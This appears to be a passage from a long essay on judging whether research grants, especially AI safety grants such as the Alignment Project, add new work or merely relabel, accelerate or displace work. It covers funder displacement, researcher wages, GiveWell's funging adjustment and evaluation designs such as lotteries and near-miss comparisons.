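A high correlation describes differences between models, so it does not prove that a particular result is relabeled capability work. A researcher can avoid the problem by testing a method on one model with and without the change. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy across language models, but it can still be a fair way to compare methods on a single model. In the 2026 experiment in which Claude agents corrected faults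 in small models, the agents retrained the models they were given, so a larger model can't explain their gains. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to rules such as comparing methods on a single model once a benchmark becomes popular.

The correlation between a safety benchmark and capability also doesn't show what a laboratory would have done without a grant. A grant might lead to an entirely new project that uses TruthfulQA. Another laboratory might have studied attacks on safeguards for years, using a benchmark that has little to do with capability, and rename that work to apply for safety funding. The correlation is better evidence about timing. If a safety property improves as models become more capable, a grant to improve it may only bring forward what the next generation of models would have achieved anyway.

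### What relabeled work can still change

A grant for relabeled work can still make a difference. It may free the laboratory's own money for more research, and the foundation may improve the project slightly, for example by asking for the extra month of experiments on lying.

A new label can help existing work reach new readers, because people find papers by searching for words. A researcher who studies deception might never read a paper on medical errors, but a new title and introduction could lead her to a method she needs. The label helps her only if it is accurate. If the method detects only honest mistakes, she has wasted her time. An accurate label costs very little, so a foundation that wants existing work to reach new readers could pay for a good literature review instead of a two-year project.

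Despite these benefits, relabeling inflates measures of how fast a field is growing. Suppose researchers publish 100 papers on deception one year and 160 the next, but 40 of the 160 are robustness papers under a new name. Deception research appears to have grown by 60% when it grew by only 20%, and robustness research appears to have produced 40 fewer papers than it actually did. Another funder who sees these figures might decide that deception research has enough money and support something else.

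The climate markers show how large this error could be. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 projects that were relevant to climate change but that donors had not marked. Marking them all would have more than doubled the recorded number of climate projects without any change in aid. Most of these unmarked projects concerned adaptation, for which donors introduced a separate marker in January 2010. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, the share of bilateral aid with a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009, and the new marker could account for part of that increase.

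A foundation that wants to measure growth should search earlier years for the same kind of work under its older names. Michaelowa and Michaelowa applied one list of keywords to all fourteen years of projects, regardless of what the donors had called them at the time, so they could compare the years on the same basis.

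## When funded work displaces other work or other money

A study that exists only because of a grant may have displaced another study. The researchers may have left other work to carry it out. Another funder may have held back money it would have spent on the same project, or moved it elsewhere. Or the grant may have raised salaries and computing prices, so that everyone else's budget buys less research. A foundation can learn about abandoned projects by asking its grantees, and other funders may tell it when they move their money. It will probably never notice a rise in pay, because the loss is spread in small amounts across laboratories it has never dealt with.

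### Researchers who leave other work

Suppose again that a laboratory hires a researcher away from a study of AI security. Her old employer and the people who would have used the study's results lose first. The employer will usually try to replace her, which passes the loss to wherever the replacement comes from. If it recruits someone from a university, and the university fills that post with a graduate who would otherwise have written software for a bank, research loses only some experience and the months each post stood empty. If the university finds nobody suitable, the loss stays within research. The final loss therefore depends on both what the researcher gave up and how many capable people are available outside the field.

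How quickly the loss reverses depends on what the researcher left behind. A doctoral student who puts a dataset aside for a year can usually pick it up again. A team that has broken up is harder to rebuild, because changing back to an old subject is difficult, just as leaving it was. Some displacement probably reverses by itself, though. The effect of the NIH's targeted grants on what scientists studied faded after four to five years, so scientists may have returned to the subjects they had left for some of their time.

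A grant can also lead researchers outside the funded project to stop their own work. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) describe how a firm without a government contract may drop its own research because it expects the contractor to reach the market first. A university group might likewise abandon a study of deception when a better-funded rival announces the same one. The field then loses a second attempt, which might have been a waste of time or might have caught an error in the first.

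Over decades, a country can add research without displacing other research. Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, a review of about twenty years of studies, describes work by Akerman and colleagues (2025) on public agricultural research centers that Brazil set up from the 1970s onward. The centers increased research on Brazil's own soils and crops without crowding out research at other institutions. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to build a field slowly, but it is weak evidence about a two-year grant, which has to recruit from people who already have the skills.

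### Public money and companies' own research

Most of the evidence on whether one funder's money displaces another's is about governments and companies. David and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simple model of a company's research budget. The company ranks possible projects by expected return and funds them in order, stopping when the next project would return less than the cost of financing it. Once the company has spent its own profits, it has to borrow or sell shares, which costs more.

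If a company cannot raise any more money, a grant increases its research spending by the full amount of the grant. If it could have raised more at a higher cost, it would have paid for some of the work anyway, so its research spending grows by less than the grant. If the award reassures investors, so that the company can raise money more cheaply, it may add money of its own, which economists call *crowding in*. A laboratory with no reserves and no other funder resembles the company that cannot raise money, unlike a famous laboratory that several foundations are competing to support.

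Funders can make displacement worse by trying to pick winners. An agency under pressure to show a high success rate will favor projects with high expected returns, which are the ones companies are most likely to finance themselves. Similarly, a foundation that wants an impressive list of papers will be tempted to choose the proposals most likely to succeed, which other foundations often want to fund too.

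David and colleagues assembled 33 sets of results from 35 years of research. In 11 of them, public money on balance replaced private research spending. Replacement was more common in studies of firms or parts of firms (9 of 19) than in studies of industries or whole countries (2 of 14). Cunningham and colleagues noticed the same contrast in their later review. For each public dollar, individual results ranged from a dollar of private spending lost to a dollar gained. David and colleagues doubted that a single right answer existed, since the studies covered different industries, periods and kinds of public support.

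Even within one dataset, the answer could depend on which companies the researchers included. Blank and Stigler (1957), who began this line of research, looked at 1,564 American manufacturers in 1951. Those with government contracts had proportionally fewer scientists working on private research, which suggests that government work replaced some private work. The difference almost disappeared among firms that did any research, and it reversed among firms with more than 5,000 employees.

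More recent evidence is more favorable to subsidies. In *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, Dimos and Pugh (2016) analyzed 52 studies published since 2000 on subsidies to firms. They used meta-regression, which treats each study's estimates as data and adjusts for differences in methods and samples. They also corrected for journals' tendency to publish some results more readily than others. They rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private spending, but found no evidence of substantial additionality.

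In this literature, additionality usually means that a firm adds money of its own. By that definition, a firm that receives $400,000 and leaves its own spending unchanged shows no additionality, even though total research spending rises by $400,000. Most foundations would be happy with that increase. The estimates also vary widely around the average. Ugur and Trushin point out that more than 40% of those in Dimos and Pugh's analysis showed crowding out or no effect.

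Fornaro concludes more firmly that public support raises private research spending. His review warrants some caution because it is part of a project funded by Business Finland, the Finnish government's innovation agency. But he includes unfavorable results, such as a 2026 study by Takalo and colleagues in which Finland's direct subsidies reduced welfare because of the cost of applying for them.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how long studies track spending. David and colleagues describe a study by Toole (1999), which found that American drug companies spent more on their own research six to eight years after an increase in public basic research. A 1% increase in the stock of public research was associated with an increase of about 0.5% in the companies' spending. A three-year evaluation would have missed this effect.

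None of these figures is a good estimate of how foundations respond to one another. A company that receives a subsidy can take the money it saves out of research by paying it to shareholders, whereas a displaced foundation still has the money to give away.

### HIV and the rest of health aid

Aid donors resemble foundations more closely, because they also divide a budget among causes. In the 2000s, health specialists worried that the rapid growth of aid for HIV was drawing money away from other diseases. Shiffman (2008) found that aid for other health concerns had grown only modestly, or even declined in relative terms, while HIV aid increased.

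An area's share of funding can fall without any displacement. In an invented example, total health aid rises from $100 million to $200 million, and HIV aid rises from $10 million to $100 million. Aid for everything else grows from $90 million to $100 million, but its share falls from 90% to 50%. Whether HIV aid displaced anything depends on what donors would have given otherwise. If they would have raised other aid to $130 million, HIV aid displaced $30 million. If the extra money came only because voters cared about HIV, HIV aid displaced nothing. Lordan, Tang and Carmignani wrote in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?* (2011) that nobody had yet fully analyzed whether HIV was diverting money from other concerns.

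Displacement can also happen after the money arrives. Grépin (2012), in *HIV donor funding has both boosted and curbed the delivery of different...*, found evidence that HIV funding in sub-Saharan Africa from 2003 to 2010 strengthened some other health services and crowded out others. For example, a clinic that a donor builds for HIV patients may have a laboratory that other patients can use, while its salaries attract nurses from a nearby vaccination service. A large grant for research on deception could similarly help other groups in a department while drawing staff away from them.

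### What GiveWell subtracts

GiveWell, an American organization that directs donations to global health programs, tries to quantify this. Its *Revisiting leverage* (2018) uses *leverage* for a donor's influence in bringing in other people's money, and *funging* (from "fungibility") for funder displacement, in which a donor's money crowds out money that would have come from elsewhere.

In its early years, GiveWell made no adjustment for either. It counted all of a program's costs equally, no matter who paid them. For a charity that treats parasitic worms, for example, it included the cost of the drugs even when a donor had provided them free. This method was simple and hard to manipulate, but it could not distinguish a donation that created a program from one that saved another donor money. GiveWell later began to adjust for both effects.

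The basic reasoning fits into a short formula. Let $P$ be the value of a project, $q$ the probability that another funder would have paid for it, and $v$ the value of what that funder does with the money if it doesn't have to. With probability $1-q$ the project would not have happened, so the grant gains $P$. With probability $q$ it would have happened anyway, and the grant gains only what the other funder does instead. The expected value of the grant is

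$$(1-q)P + qv$$

Suppose that $q$ is 0.6, the project is worth 10 and the freed money is worth 4. The grant is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. A foundation that ignored the other funder would claim 10, and one that subtracted the other funder's likely contribution but ignored the freed money would claim 4.

A foundation should compare the 6.4 with the value of its best alternative. If it could instead fund a project worth 7 that nobody else would support, it should do that, even though the first project is better. But when two foundations both reason this way, they can produce less in total. Suppose each has its own alternative worth 7, but assumes that the other's is worth only 4 and that the other has a 60% chance of funding the shared project. Each then values a grant to the shared project at 6.4 and funds its own alternative instead. Together they produce 14, and the best project gets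 nothing. If one of them had funded it, they would have produced 17. Each foundation was wrong about what the other would do and how much the other's alternative was worth, so they would have done better to talk to each other.

In practice $q$ is a guess. GiveWell (2024), replying to a reader, explains that it picks a best guess, such as 20%, because it has to decide whether to make the grant. It also publishes a 25th to 75th percentile range to show its uncertainty. Setting $q$ to 0.2 changes the result in the example from 6.4 to 8.8, so the guess can easily change a decision. GiveWell lists funging as a major area of uncertainty for its preventive malaria drug program.

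The value $v$ is no easier to estimate. A forum post, *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding*, argues that people in effective charities give too little attention to that counterfactual use. Relatively few donors support most such charities, and those where the post's author worked often received 80% or more of their money from a single funder. If that funder is thoughtful, it would have found something nearly as good to do with the money. In such a field $v$ may be close to $P$, in which case displacing another funder loses little value. By the same argument, a new project that wins that funder's money adds less than it appears to, because some other project goes unfunded.

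Claims of leverage need the same skepticism. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging the donor. Suppose a foundation gives $100,000 to a project after another has promised $900,000, and then announces that it attracted nine dollars for each one it gave. The larger funder had probably already decided to support the project, and may have been willing to cover all of it. GiveWell guesses that a donor's true impact is higher when the other funder contributes much less than the donor, since a funder paying a small share is more likely to have joined because someone else was paying the rest.

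### The Alignment Project

These questions apply to the Alignment Project, a large pooled AI safety fund that pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, leads it. The fund opened in 2025 with £15 million, according to ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. The official grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, gave typical awards as £50,000 to £1 million. The fund's backers at the time included the British and Canadian AI institutes, two other British public funders (UKRI and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), Amazon Web Services, the AI developer Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

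OpenAI and Microsoft joined the UK's international coalition in February 2026. The British government's announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and the total at over £27 million, for some 60 projects. It describes the money as "available", whereas the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes it as already awarded, to over 60 projects in the first round. If £27 million went to 60 projects, the average award was £450,000, and OpenAI's share would pay for about 12 projects.

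All of these are gross figures. To find how much money the fund added to safety research, one would have to know what each contributor would otherwise have done with its share, and the published totals fit several answers. If OpenAI would have spent its £5.6 million on products, safety research gained the whole sum. If it would have spent the money on its own safety staff, the fund moved research out of the company without increasing the total. If it would have made its own grants to outside researchers, the fund changed mainly who chose them. UKRI might have supported other science, or other research on AI safety. For the whole fund, if $s$ is the share that contributors would have spent on safety anyway, the new money is

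$$(1-s) \times £27\text{ million}$$

This is £27 million if $s$ is 0, £13.5 million if $s$ is 0.5, and nothing if $s$ is 1. The true value of $s$ is unknown.

According to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, from the aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen and would only increase the number of vetted teams the fund could support. If so, its money in effect paid for the last projects on the list, and its effect depends on what those teams would have done without an award. We cannot tell from the statement what OpenAI would otherwise have done with the money.

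Pooling keeps two foundations from each waiting for the other, because the contributors decide together which projects to support. It also makes it harder to work out what each would have done alone, and dividing the credit is a separate problem. But even a pool of entirely new money could displace research, because its 60 teams have to hire people who might otherwise have worked on other projects.

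### Money that turns into higher pay

If a field has a fixed number of qualified people, a new funder can hire them only by offering more than they earn now. Other employers then have to match the offer or lose staff. Every budget pays for fewer researchers, even though nobody has withdrawn any money.

The size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of supply*, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when pay rises by 1%. Total spending on pay, $E$, is the number of researchers, $L$, times their average pay, so an increase in $E$ has to go into one or the other. With an elasticity of $\varepsilon$, a small increase divides as follows:

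$$\frac{\Delta L}{L} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times\frac{\Delta E}{E}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, spending 3% more brings in only 1% more researchers and raises their pay by 2%.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers earning $200,000 each, and a new foundation adds $2 million to the $20 million that others already spend. If no one else can do the work, pay rises to $220,000. The foundation employs nine people and can list everything they write, but the other funders can now afford only 91, so the field still has 100 researchers. If the supply of researchers instead has an elasticity of 1, pay rises to about $210,000 and the field grows to about 105 people. The foundation then employs between nine and ten researchers, about half of whom are additional.

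*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) looked for this effect in American wage data. Most research spending goes to pay, and Goolsbee argued that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. He found that government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defense-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may therefore be 30 to 50% too high. If an estimate of 15 additional projects is 50% too high, the true number is 10.

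*Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999), a magazine column about Goolsbee's findings, reports that his data ran from 1968 to 1994. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whom defense projects needed, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers. This makes it less likely that a general rise in engineers' pay explains the result. Postrel writes that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee claims only "a significant fraction" in his abstract. Companies with no government contract lost most, because they had to pay the higher wages out of their own budgets.

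Later evidence points partly the other way. In a 2019 paper that ITIF (2019) summarizes, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen studied industries across the OECD and firms in France. Governments may fund research in industries that are already growing, which would make public money look more effective than it is, so they used predicted changes in defense research spending. A 10% increase in government-financed research led to 4.3% more private research. According to their abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, companies also employed more researchers and did not merely pay the same ones more. But Fornaro cites a 2008 study of OECD countries by Wolff and Reinthaler in which subsidies raised research spending more than research employment, as one would expect if some of the money went into pay.

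Rising pay also helps explain why studies of whole economies find so little crowding out. If wages rise by 5% and companies keep the same staff, their research spending rises by 5% too. Public money then appears to have attracted private research, although companies are doing no more of it. David and colleagues make this point about Goolsbee's results. They add that studies of single firms are less affected, because a subsidy to one firm hardly changes engineers' pay nationwide. Rising pay is only part of the explanation, since knowledge also spreads between companies and new scientific opportunities attract public and private money at the same time.

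The supply of researchers responds least to higher pay in the first few years, because training takes time. Over time, higher pay attracts more people, and university grants often fund doctoral students who add to the supply. David and colleagues therefore expect crowding out to weaken in the long run. A foundation that spends part of its budget on training may later suffer less from rising pay than one that only competes for experienced staff.

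An AI safety grant is more likely to displace other safety work when it requires scarce specialists. If a project can use any good machine-learning engineer, it recruits from a large labor market, where a few million pounds will hardly affect pay. But a project that needs one of the few people with years of experience in a specialty may just outbid another safety group for that person. The higher salary might still do some good by keeping them from leaving for a better-paid job elsewhere.

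The price of computing should behave differently. Safety researchers rent the same kinds of processors as large AI companies, so their grants are probably too small a share of demand to affect the market price. The risk of displacing other work is greater where access is rationed. If a funded project reserves half of a university's only cluster for a month, other users lose that half immediately, but they can have it back when the month ends, much sooner than anyone could train another researcher.

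### When the lost work was worth losing

Displacement is bad for a funder only if the lost work served its purpose better than what replaced it. Suppose that a new study of deception is worth 10 units to AI safety. The net gain depends on what the researcher would have done instead, as these invented values show:

| Work given up | Its value to AI safety | Net gain to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A better safety study | 12 | −2 |
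| A weaker safety study | 8 | 2 |
| Research in chemistry | 0 | 10 |
| Work that makes AI systems more dangerous | −5 | 15 |

The displaced chemistry research is still a loss to that field, and a funder that cares about science in general should subtract its value from the grant's benefits. A government research council might therefore reject a grant that a safety foundation would be right to make.

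The same applies to another funder's money. With $q$ at 0.6 and a project worth 10, the grant is worth 11.2 to the field if the displaced funder supports something worth 12 instead, which is more than the 10 from a grant that displaced nobody. If the other funder supports work worth −5, the grant is worth only 1. If that work is worth less than about −6.7, the grant does harm.

Safety funders will be most tempted to claim the gain in the last row of the table, which is also the easiest to exaggerate. People disagree about which research makes AI more dangerous, and some of the research that does also makes systems safer. A company that loses a researcher will also usually hire another. If it has an 80% chance of replacing her with someone equally good, her departure prevents only a fifth of the harm on average, and the net gain falls from 15 to 11. A foundation that counts departures from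 AI companies among its benefits should find out how quickly the companies filled the posts.

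## How to judge which outcome a grant had

The best evidence of what an applicant would have done without a grant comes from records the funder makes before and during the award, most of which it can't recreate later. Until the funder announces its decision, an applicant has to plan for both answers, so she usually has some idea of what she would do without the money. A year later, she has little reason to remember that plan if she won, or to talk to the funder if she lost.

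### Before the award

Funders should ask applicants what they will do if the application is rejected, in enough detail for somebody to check later. A useful answer would be "Two of us will run the first experiment from January on the university's computers, and we will drop the second." It states when the work would start, how large it would be and what it would cover, which the funder needs to know to tell new work from accelerated or scaled-up work. "We would struggle to continue" is too vague to check. Funders should also ask where else the applicant has applied, when those funders will decide, and which have already refused.

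The funder should also save dated evidence of earlier work on the same question, such as talks, code, old proposals and preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It will need this evidence to recognize relabeled work.

Applicants have a reason to claim that they would cancel their projects without the grant. The funder can check how often such claims are true by tracking the applicants it rejects. If 30 rejected applicants had said they would cancel and 12 carried out their projects anyway, the funder can reasonably put the chance that a winner's identical claim is true at about 60%, or somewhat lower if winners are better at finding other money.

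Finally, the funder should name a specific result and forecast its probability with and without the grant. The forecast with the grant is of little use alone, because funders choose projects they expect to succeed. A high probability may reflect the quality of the project rather than any effect of the money.

In 2026 the maker of an AI forecasting tool tried this on 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking donations. The tool estimated the chance that outsiders would make documented use of each project's new work by the end of 2028 if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, it estimated the chance that two leading AI developers or government safety institutes would document using those tools in official evaluations. That chance was 21% with no donation, 25% with $500,000 and 31% with $1.96 million, so the full donation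 added an estimated 10 percentage points. For Timaeus, another research group, the estimated chance of reaching its own target was 46% with no donation and 49% with $589,000.

The forecasts for no donation included the chance that other donors would step in, so the differences already partly account for funder displacement, but they are still weak evidence. The targets varied in difficulty and importance, so the differences do not rank the proposals. The tool searched the web without contacting the applicants, who know most about their own plans. And since each project will receive only one sum of money, nobody can observe whether the 10 points were right. People can only check whether, over many projects, results with a forecast of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

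### When the funder decides

The funder should keep every reviewer's score, the final ranking and the reason for each rejection. An applicant who lost because the budget ran out is a much better comparison for funded applicants than one whose proposal the reviewers thought unsound. If the final board overrode the scores, the funder should record that too, because the ranking no longer explains who got the money.

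The funder should also ask all applicants, before they know the result, for permission to contact them later. Frontier Economics' *Rapid evidence review of counterfactual methodologies to evaluate research & innovation programmes* (2024), commissioned by the public funder UKRI, lists the need for such permission among the general obstacles to evaluating research grants. Many rejected applicants will not reply even if they gave permission, so the funder should collect enough information to find their later papers and jobs in public records.

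### After the work is done

At the end of the chosen horizon, the funder should compare the winners' projects with those of the *near-misses*, the applicants who came closest to winning. This comparison can help identify the kind of effect the grants had, as well as its average size. If the near-misses mostly abandoned their projects, the winners' projects were probably new work. If they finished a year later or with half the staff, the grants probably accelerated or enlarged the work. If a near-miss published the proposed experiments under the heading of "robustness", the applicant had probably relabeled an existing project. The work that near-misses did instead of their proposed projects suggests what the winners gave up.

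How reliable these comparisons are depends on why some applicants won and others lost. They are most reliable when winners are chosen by lottery. Reviewers remove the unsound proposals, perhaps fund a few outstanding ones, and draw lots among the rest. Apart from the award, winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance, so the average difference in what they do later estimates the award's effect. The estimate applies only to proposals that entered the draw, and it excludes any effect of applying, because both groups applied.

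Funders hardly ever run randomized evaluations of grants. Frontier Economics searched for such evaluations of research and innovation programs and found one, by Kleine and colleagues (2022). It covered British vouchers of up to £5,000 that let small firms hire an outside expert for an innovation project. More than 6,600 firms applied between 2012 and 2016, and 3,100 of those that met the minimum criteria won vouchers in a lottery. Winners were more likely to obtain other outside funding for innovation and to set up new ways of managing innovation. Kleine and colleagues found no lasting effect on patents, trademarks or designs, though they may not have waited long enough to see one.

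Even this trial obtained data from only 356 losers, compared with 1,107 winners, although losers outnumbered winners. A third of the winners never used their vouchers, so the main estimate is the effect of being offered a voucher.

The quick review that found only one trial covered 30 studies in full, all in English, so it may have missed others. Other funders have experimented with lotteries, and Stafford (2025) points to a catalogue of such trials. But a trial of a lottery does not necessarily measure additionality. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) sketches a trial that would compare projects chosen by lottery with projects chosen by a panel. Both groups would get money, so the result would show which method picks better projects. To learn whether the projects needed the money, the funder would also have to follow those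 that lost the lottery.

Without a lottery, a funder that ranks its applicants can compare those just above and just below the cutoff, as Jacob and Lefgren did at the NIH. Frontier Economics describes a smaller example from the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, where experts scored firms' research proposals and the government funded those with at least 75 points out of 100. In a sample of 612 firms, the subsidies increased patent applications, especially by small firms. This method measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, and it fails if the cutoff determines anything besides who gets the grant. For example, if a foundation recommends its near-misses to another funder, the method compares getting a grant with getting a recommendation.

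A funder with neither a lottery nor a usable cutoff can match each winner with similar researchers who did not win, and compare how much the two groups changed:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{funded}} - (Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}})_{\text{matched}}$$

Here $Y$ is the average output of each group. If funded laboratories went from two papers a year on deception to five, and matched laboratories went from two to four, the estimated effect is one paper a year. Subtracting the earlier output removes any fixed difference between the groups, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the grants. Researchers often apply when they have a promising new idea, so the winners' output might have risen faster anyway. An evaluator can check whether the two groups' output changed in parallel before the award, but cannot observe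 whether it would have continued to do so without the grants.

Smart, a British program for small firms, had good comparison firms for those it funded, because some applicants passed the quality threshold and were turned down only for lack of budget. Its evaluators compared 293 funded firms with 189 unfunded ones, some of which had scored just below the threshold. At first they found little effect in the full sample. The evidence for higher employment and turnover became strong only when they added a later period, for which they used the firms' own forecasts.

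A Danish study of research grants from 2001 to 2008 shows how much the choice of evidence can matter. Bloch and colleagues (2014) matched winners with rejected applicants and found that winners were 7 percentage points more likely to become professors, but found only limited evidence that they published more or received more citations. When surveyed, more than nine in ten winners said the grant had given them the opportunity to produce very novel results. These findings could both be true, since novel work may not receive more citations. But the survey could not show how many rejected applicants had also produced novel results, and the researchers did not know which rejected applicants had found other grants.

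All three comparisons can also make displacement look like additionality. Suppose a winner hires a researcher away from a near-miss. The winner completes one more project and the near-miss one fewer, so the comparison shows a gain of two projects, although the field has gained none. In a small field, where winners and losers recruit from the same people, the evaluator has to check where the winners' new staff came from.

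A structured case study can show how a single funded project came about, though it cannot estimate the average effect of grants. In one version, called *process tracing*, the evaluator writes down in advance what she would expect to find if the project depended on the grant and what she would expect if it didn't, then checks the evidence. A job advertisement that appeared only after the award would be evidence that the project depended on the grant, while a half-finished draft from the previous year would be evidence against it. Carter and colleagues warn that in development finance there may be too little such evidence to reach a conclusion. Research projects probably leave more of it, in drafts, code histories and requests for computing time.

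### What sixty awards can support

The Alignment Project's first round shows how much these designs can do in a fairly large AI safety program. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the program received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, leaving 41 shortlisted applicants without an award.

The number of applicants limits how small an effect a comparison can detect. With $n_1$ funded and $n_2$ unfunded applicants, the smallest effect that a study has a 90% chance of detecting, by the usual 5% standard of significance, is about

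$$d = 3.24\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

The unit of $d$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies between applicants. The table applies the formula to several comparisons that the Alignment Project might have made. In the hypothetical lottery, the funder supports the best 30 of the 101 proposals outright, rejects the weakest 20 and draws lots among the other 51 for the remaining 30 awards.

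| Comparison | Funded | Unfunded | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners and losers of the lottery | 30 | 21 | 0.92 |
| All winners and the shortlisted near-misses | 60 | 41 | 0.66 |
| All winners and three matched early rejections each | 60 | 180 | 0.48 |
| All winners and all 700 or so early rejections | 60 | 700 | 0.44 |

If applicants' output typically varies by three papers, a comparison with the 41 near-misses would reliably detect only an effect of about two papers or more. Comparing applicants within the lottery would be fairer but less sensitive, because fewer of them take part. Adding hundreds of applicants who were rejected early would improve sensitivity only a little, because there are still only 60 winners.

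Stafford and colleagues calculate that a trial needs 132 funded projects in each of its two groups to detect a moderate effect of 0.4 standard deviations. They estimate that one large British health funder would take about seven years to enroll enough applications, and at least 17 to learn how many patients had benefited. The Alignment Project may not have several rounds to combine. The UK AI Security Institute announced that a second round would open in the summer, but has since described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

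The awards also vary too widely for their average effect to be very informative. The largest typical award is twenty times the smallest, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends lengths from 6 to 24 months. A cutoff comparison would be even weaker, because only a handful of the 101 proposals can have been close to the line. AISI also helped all the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, so even applicants who narrowly missed funding received something from the program.

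Evaluators of a program this size can still estimate the most basic quantity, the share of funded projects that would have gone ahead anyway. If 20 of the 41 near-misses carried out their projects, the best estimate is 49%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the near-misses resemble the winners, that would be enough to refute a claim that nearly all of the funded work was additional, or that hardly any was.

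The funder could then use *qualitative comparative analysis* to look for combinations of circumstances that predict which projects survive a rejection. This involves recording whether each condition is present in each case and searching for patterns. The funder might find, for instance, that every near-miss with both a permanent salary and an earlier preprint went ahead. Stafford and colleagues consider the method suitable for between 8 and 200 cases. With so few cases, a pattern can easily arise by chance, so the funder should test it on the next group of applicants.

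A foundation that makes one very large grant, perhaps to set up an institute, can't average results across many winners. It can compare the funded institute with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mixture of other institutes whose past output closely tracks that of the funded one. Frontier Economics describes a French study that tried this for four large companies in a public research program. The researchers found an acceptable mixture for only three, and the program's effect on research was positive for one, zero for another and negative for the third.

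### When the funder chooses first

A funder that kept no record of its rejected applicants may try to learn from other funders' grants. If those funders never support similar projects, it seems reasonable to conclude that they would not have supported the funder's projects either. Carter and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated data, for which they knew the right answer.

A computer simulation generated 6,000 investment projects, each with an expected return. A public investor chose 1,200 at random from those with expected returns between 2 and 4 on an arbitrary scale. Private investors then financed every remaining project with an expected return above 2. They would have financed all 1,200 public projects too, so the public investor's true additionality was zero.

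Carter and colleagues then took the part of a researcher who can see each project's characteristics and who financed it, but not how the investors made their choices. The characteristics are a good but imperfect guide to the expected return. The researcher estimates the chance that a financed project had a private investor:

$$P(\text{private} \mid x) = \Phi(\alpha + \theta x)$$

Here $x$ summarizes the project's characteristics, $\alpha$ and $\theta$ are numbers the researcher fits to the data, and $\Phi$ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability. If the result for a public project is below 50%, the researcher concludes that private investors were unlikely to want it and classes it as additional. By this test, 872 of the 1,200 projects (73%) counted as additional, although none actually were.

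The method failed because the public investor chose first. It had enough money to take most of the projects with returns between 2 and 4, so the private investments in the data mostly have higher returns. Private investors were never offered the other projects, so they had not refused them. If private investors had chosen first and left the 1,200 behind, those projects would have been additional, and the data could have looked much the same. Carter and colleagues also produced the opposite error, in which fully additional investments looked like ones that private investors would have made.

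Comparing whole countries did not solve the problem. In 1,000 simulated datasets, public investment added nothing, but public and private investors responded to the same good opportunities. A simple regression estimated, on average, that each public dollar raised total investment by $3.50. In a second case, each public dollar added one dollar, but the public investor went where private investors saw few opportunities. The regression then estimated that each public dollar reduced total investment by $2.36. An evaluator who compares research topics faces the same problem. If models start to deceive their users more often, a foundation may fund more research on deception in the same year that many other people take up the subject independently.

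The simulation resembles the position of an early funder in AI safety. If one foundation sees nearly every proposal on a new topic first and funds most of the good ones, ten years of records will contain hardly any good projects with another funder, whether the others were unwilling or just late. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Open Philanthropy, which is Transformer's main funder, as the largest philanthropic funder in the field, with about $12 million for technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project opened. Open Philanthropy's prominence doesn't establish whether its grants were additional.

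Refusals from other funders would help show which outcome a grant had. An early funder can ask applicants which funders have turned them down and why, and can check the answers with those funders. If a project isn't urgent, the early funder could sometimes let another funder decide first, but the delay is a drawback, and the other funder may refuse only because it expects the early funder to pay.

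### Why people's answers are weak evidence

Asking the people involved doesn't reliably avoid these problems, and Carter and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the answers. Entrepreneurs tend to believe that anyone would want to finance their wonderful project, so they may understate how much they needed the public money. They may also overstate it to please an evaluator who they think hopes to hear that the project depended on it. Researchers have the same two biases, which work in opposite directions, and an evaluator can't tell which is stronger in a given answer.

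Other funders are no more reliable. If an evaluator shows them a project that succeeded, they may claim with hindsight that they would have backed it. It is better to show them the original proposal without the results, and to include proposals for some projects that failed.

The staff who arranged the investment often know the most about the alternatives, but their pay or standing may depend on how much they invest, which gives them a reason to claim additionality. In a post for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, Carter adds that colleagues who question a deal should be heard despite pressure to spend money. A foundation could ask a program officer from another team to review the claim, although that officer will know less about the applicant.

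Written justifications have a similar weakness, because judging them rewards good writing. Development banks that want to use European Union grants fill in a questionnaire about what the grant will achieve, and evaluators have judged the quality of the arguments. A dated refusal from another funder is harder to embellish than a paragraph claiming that there were no alternatives.

### Stating a probability

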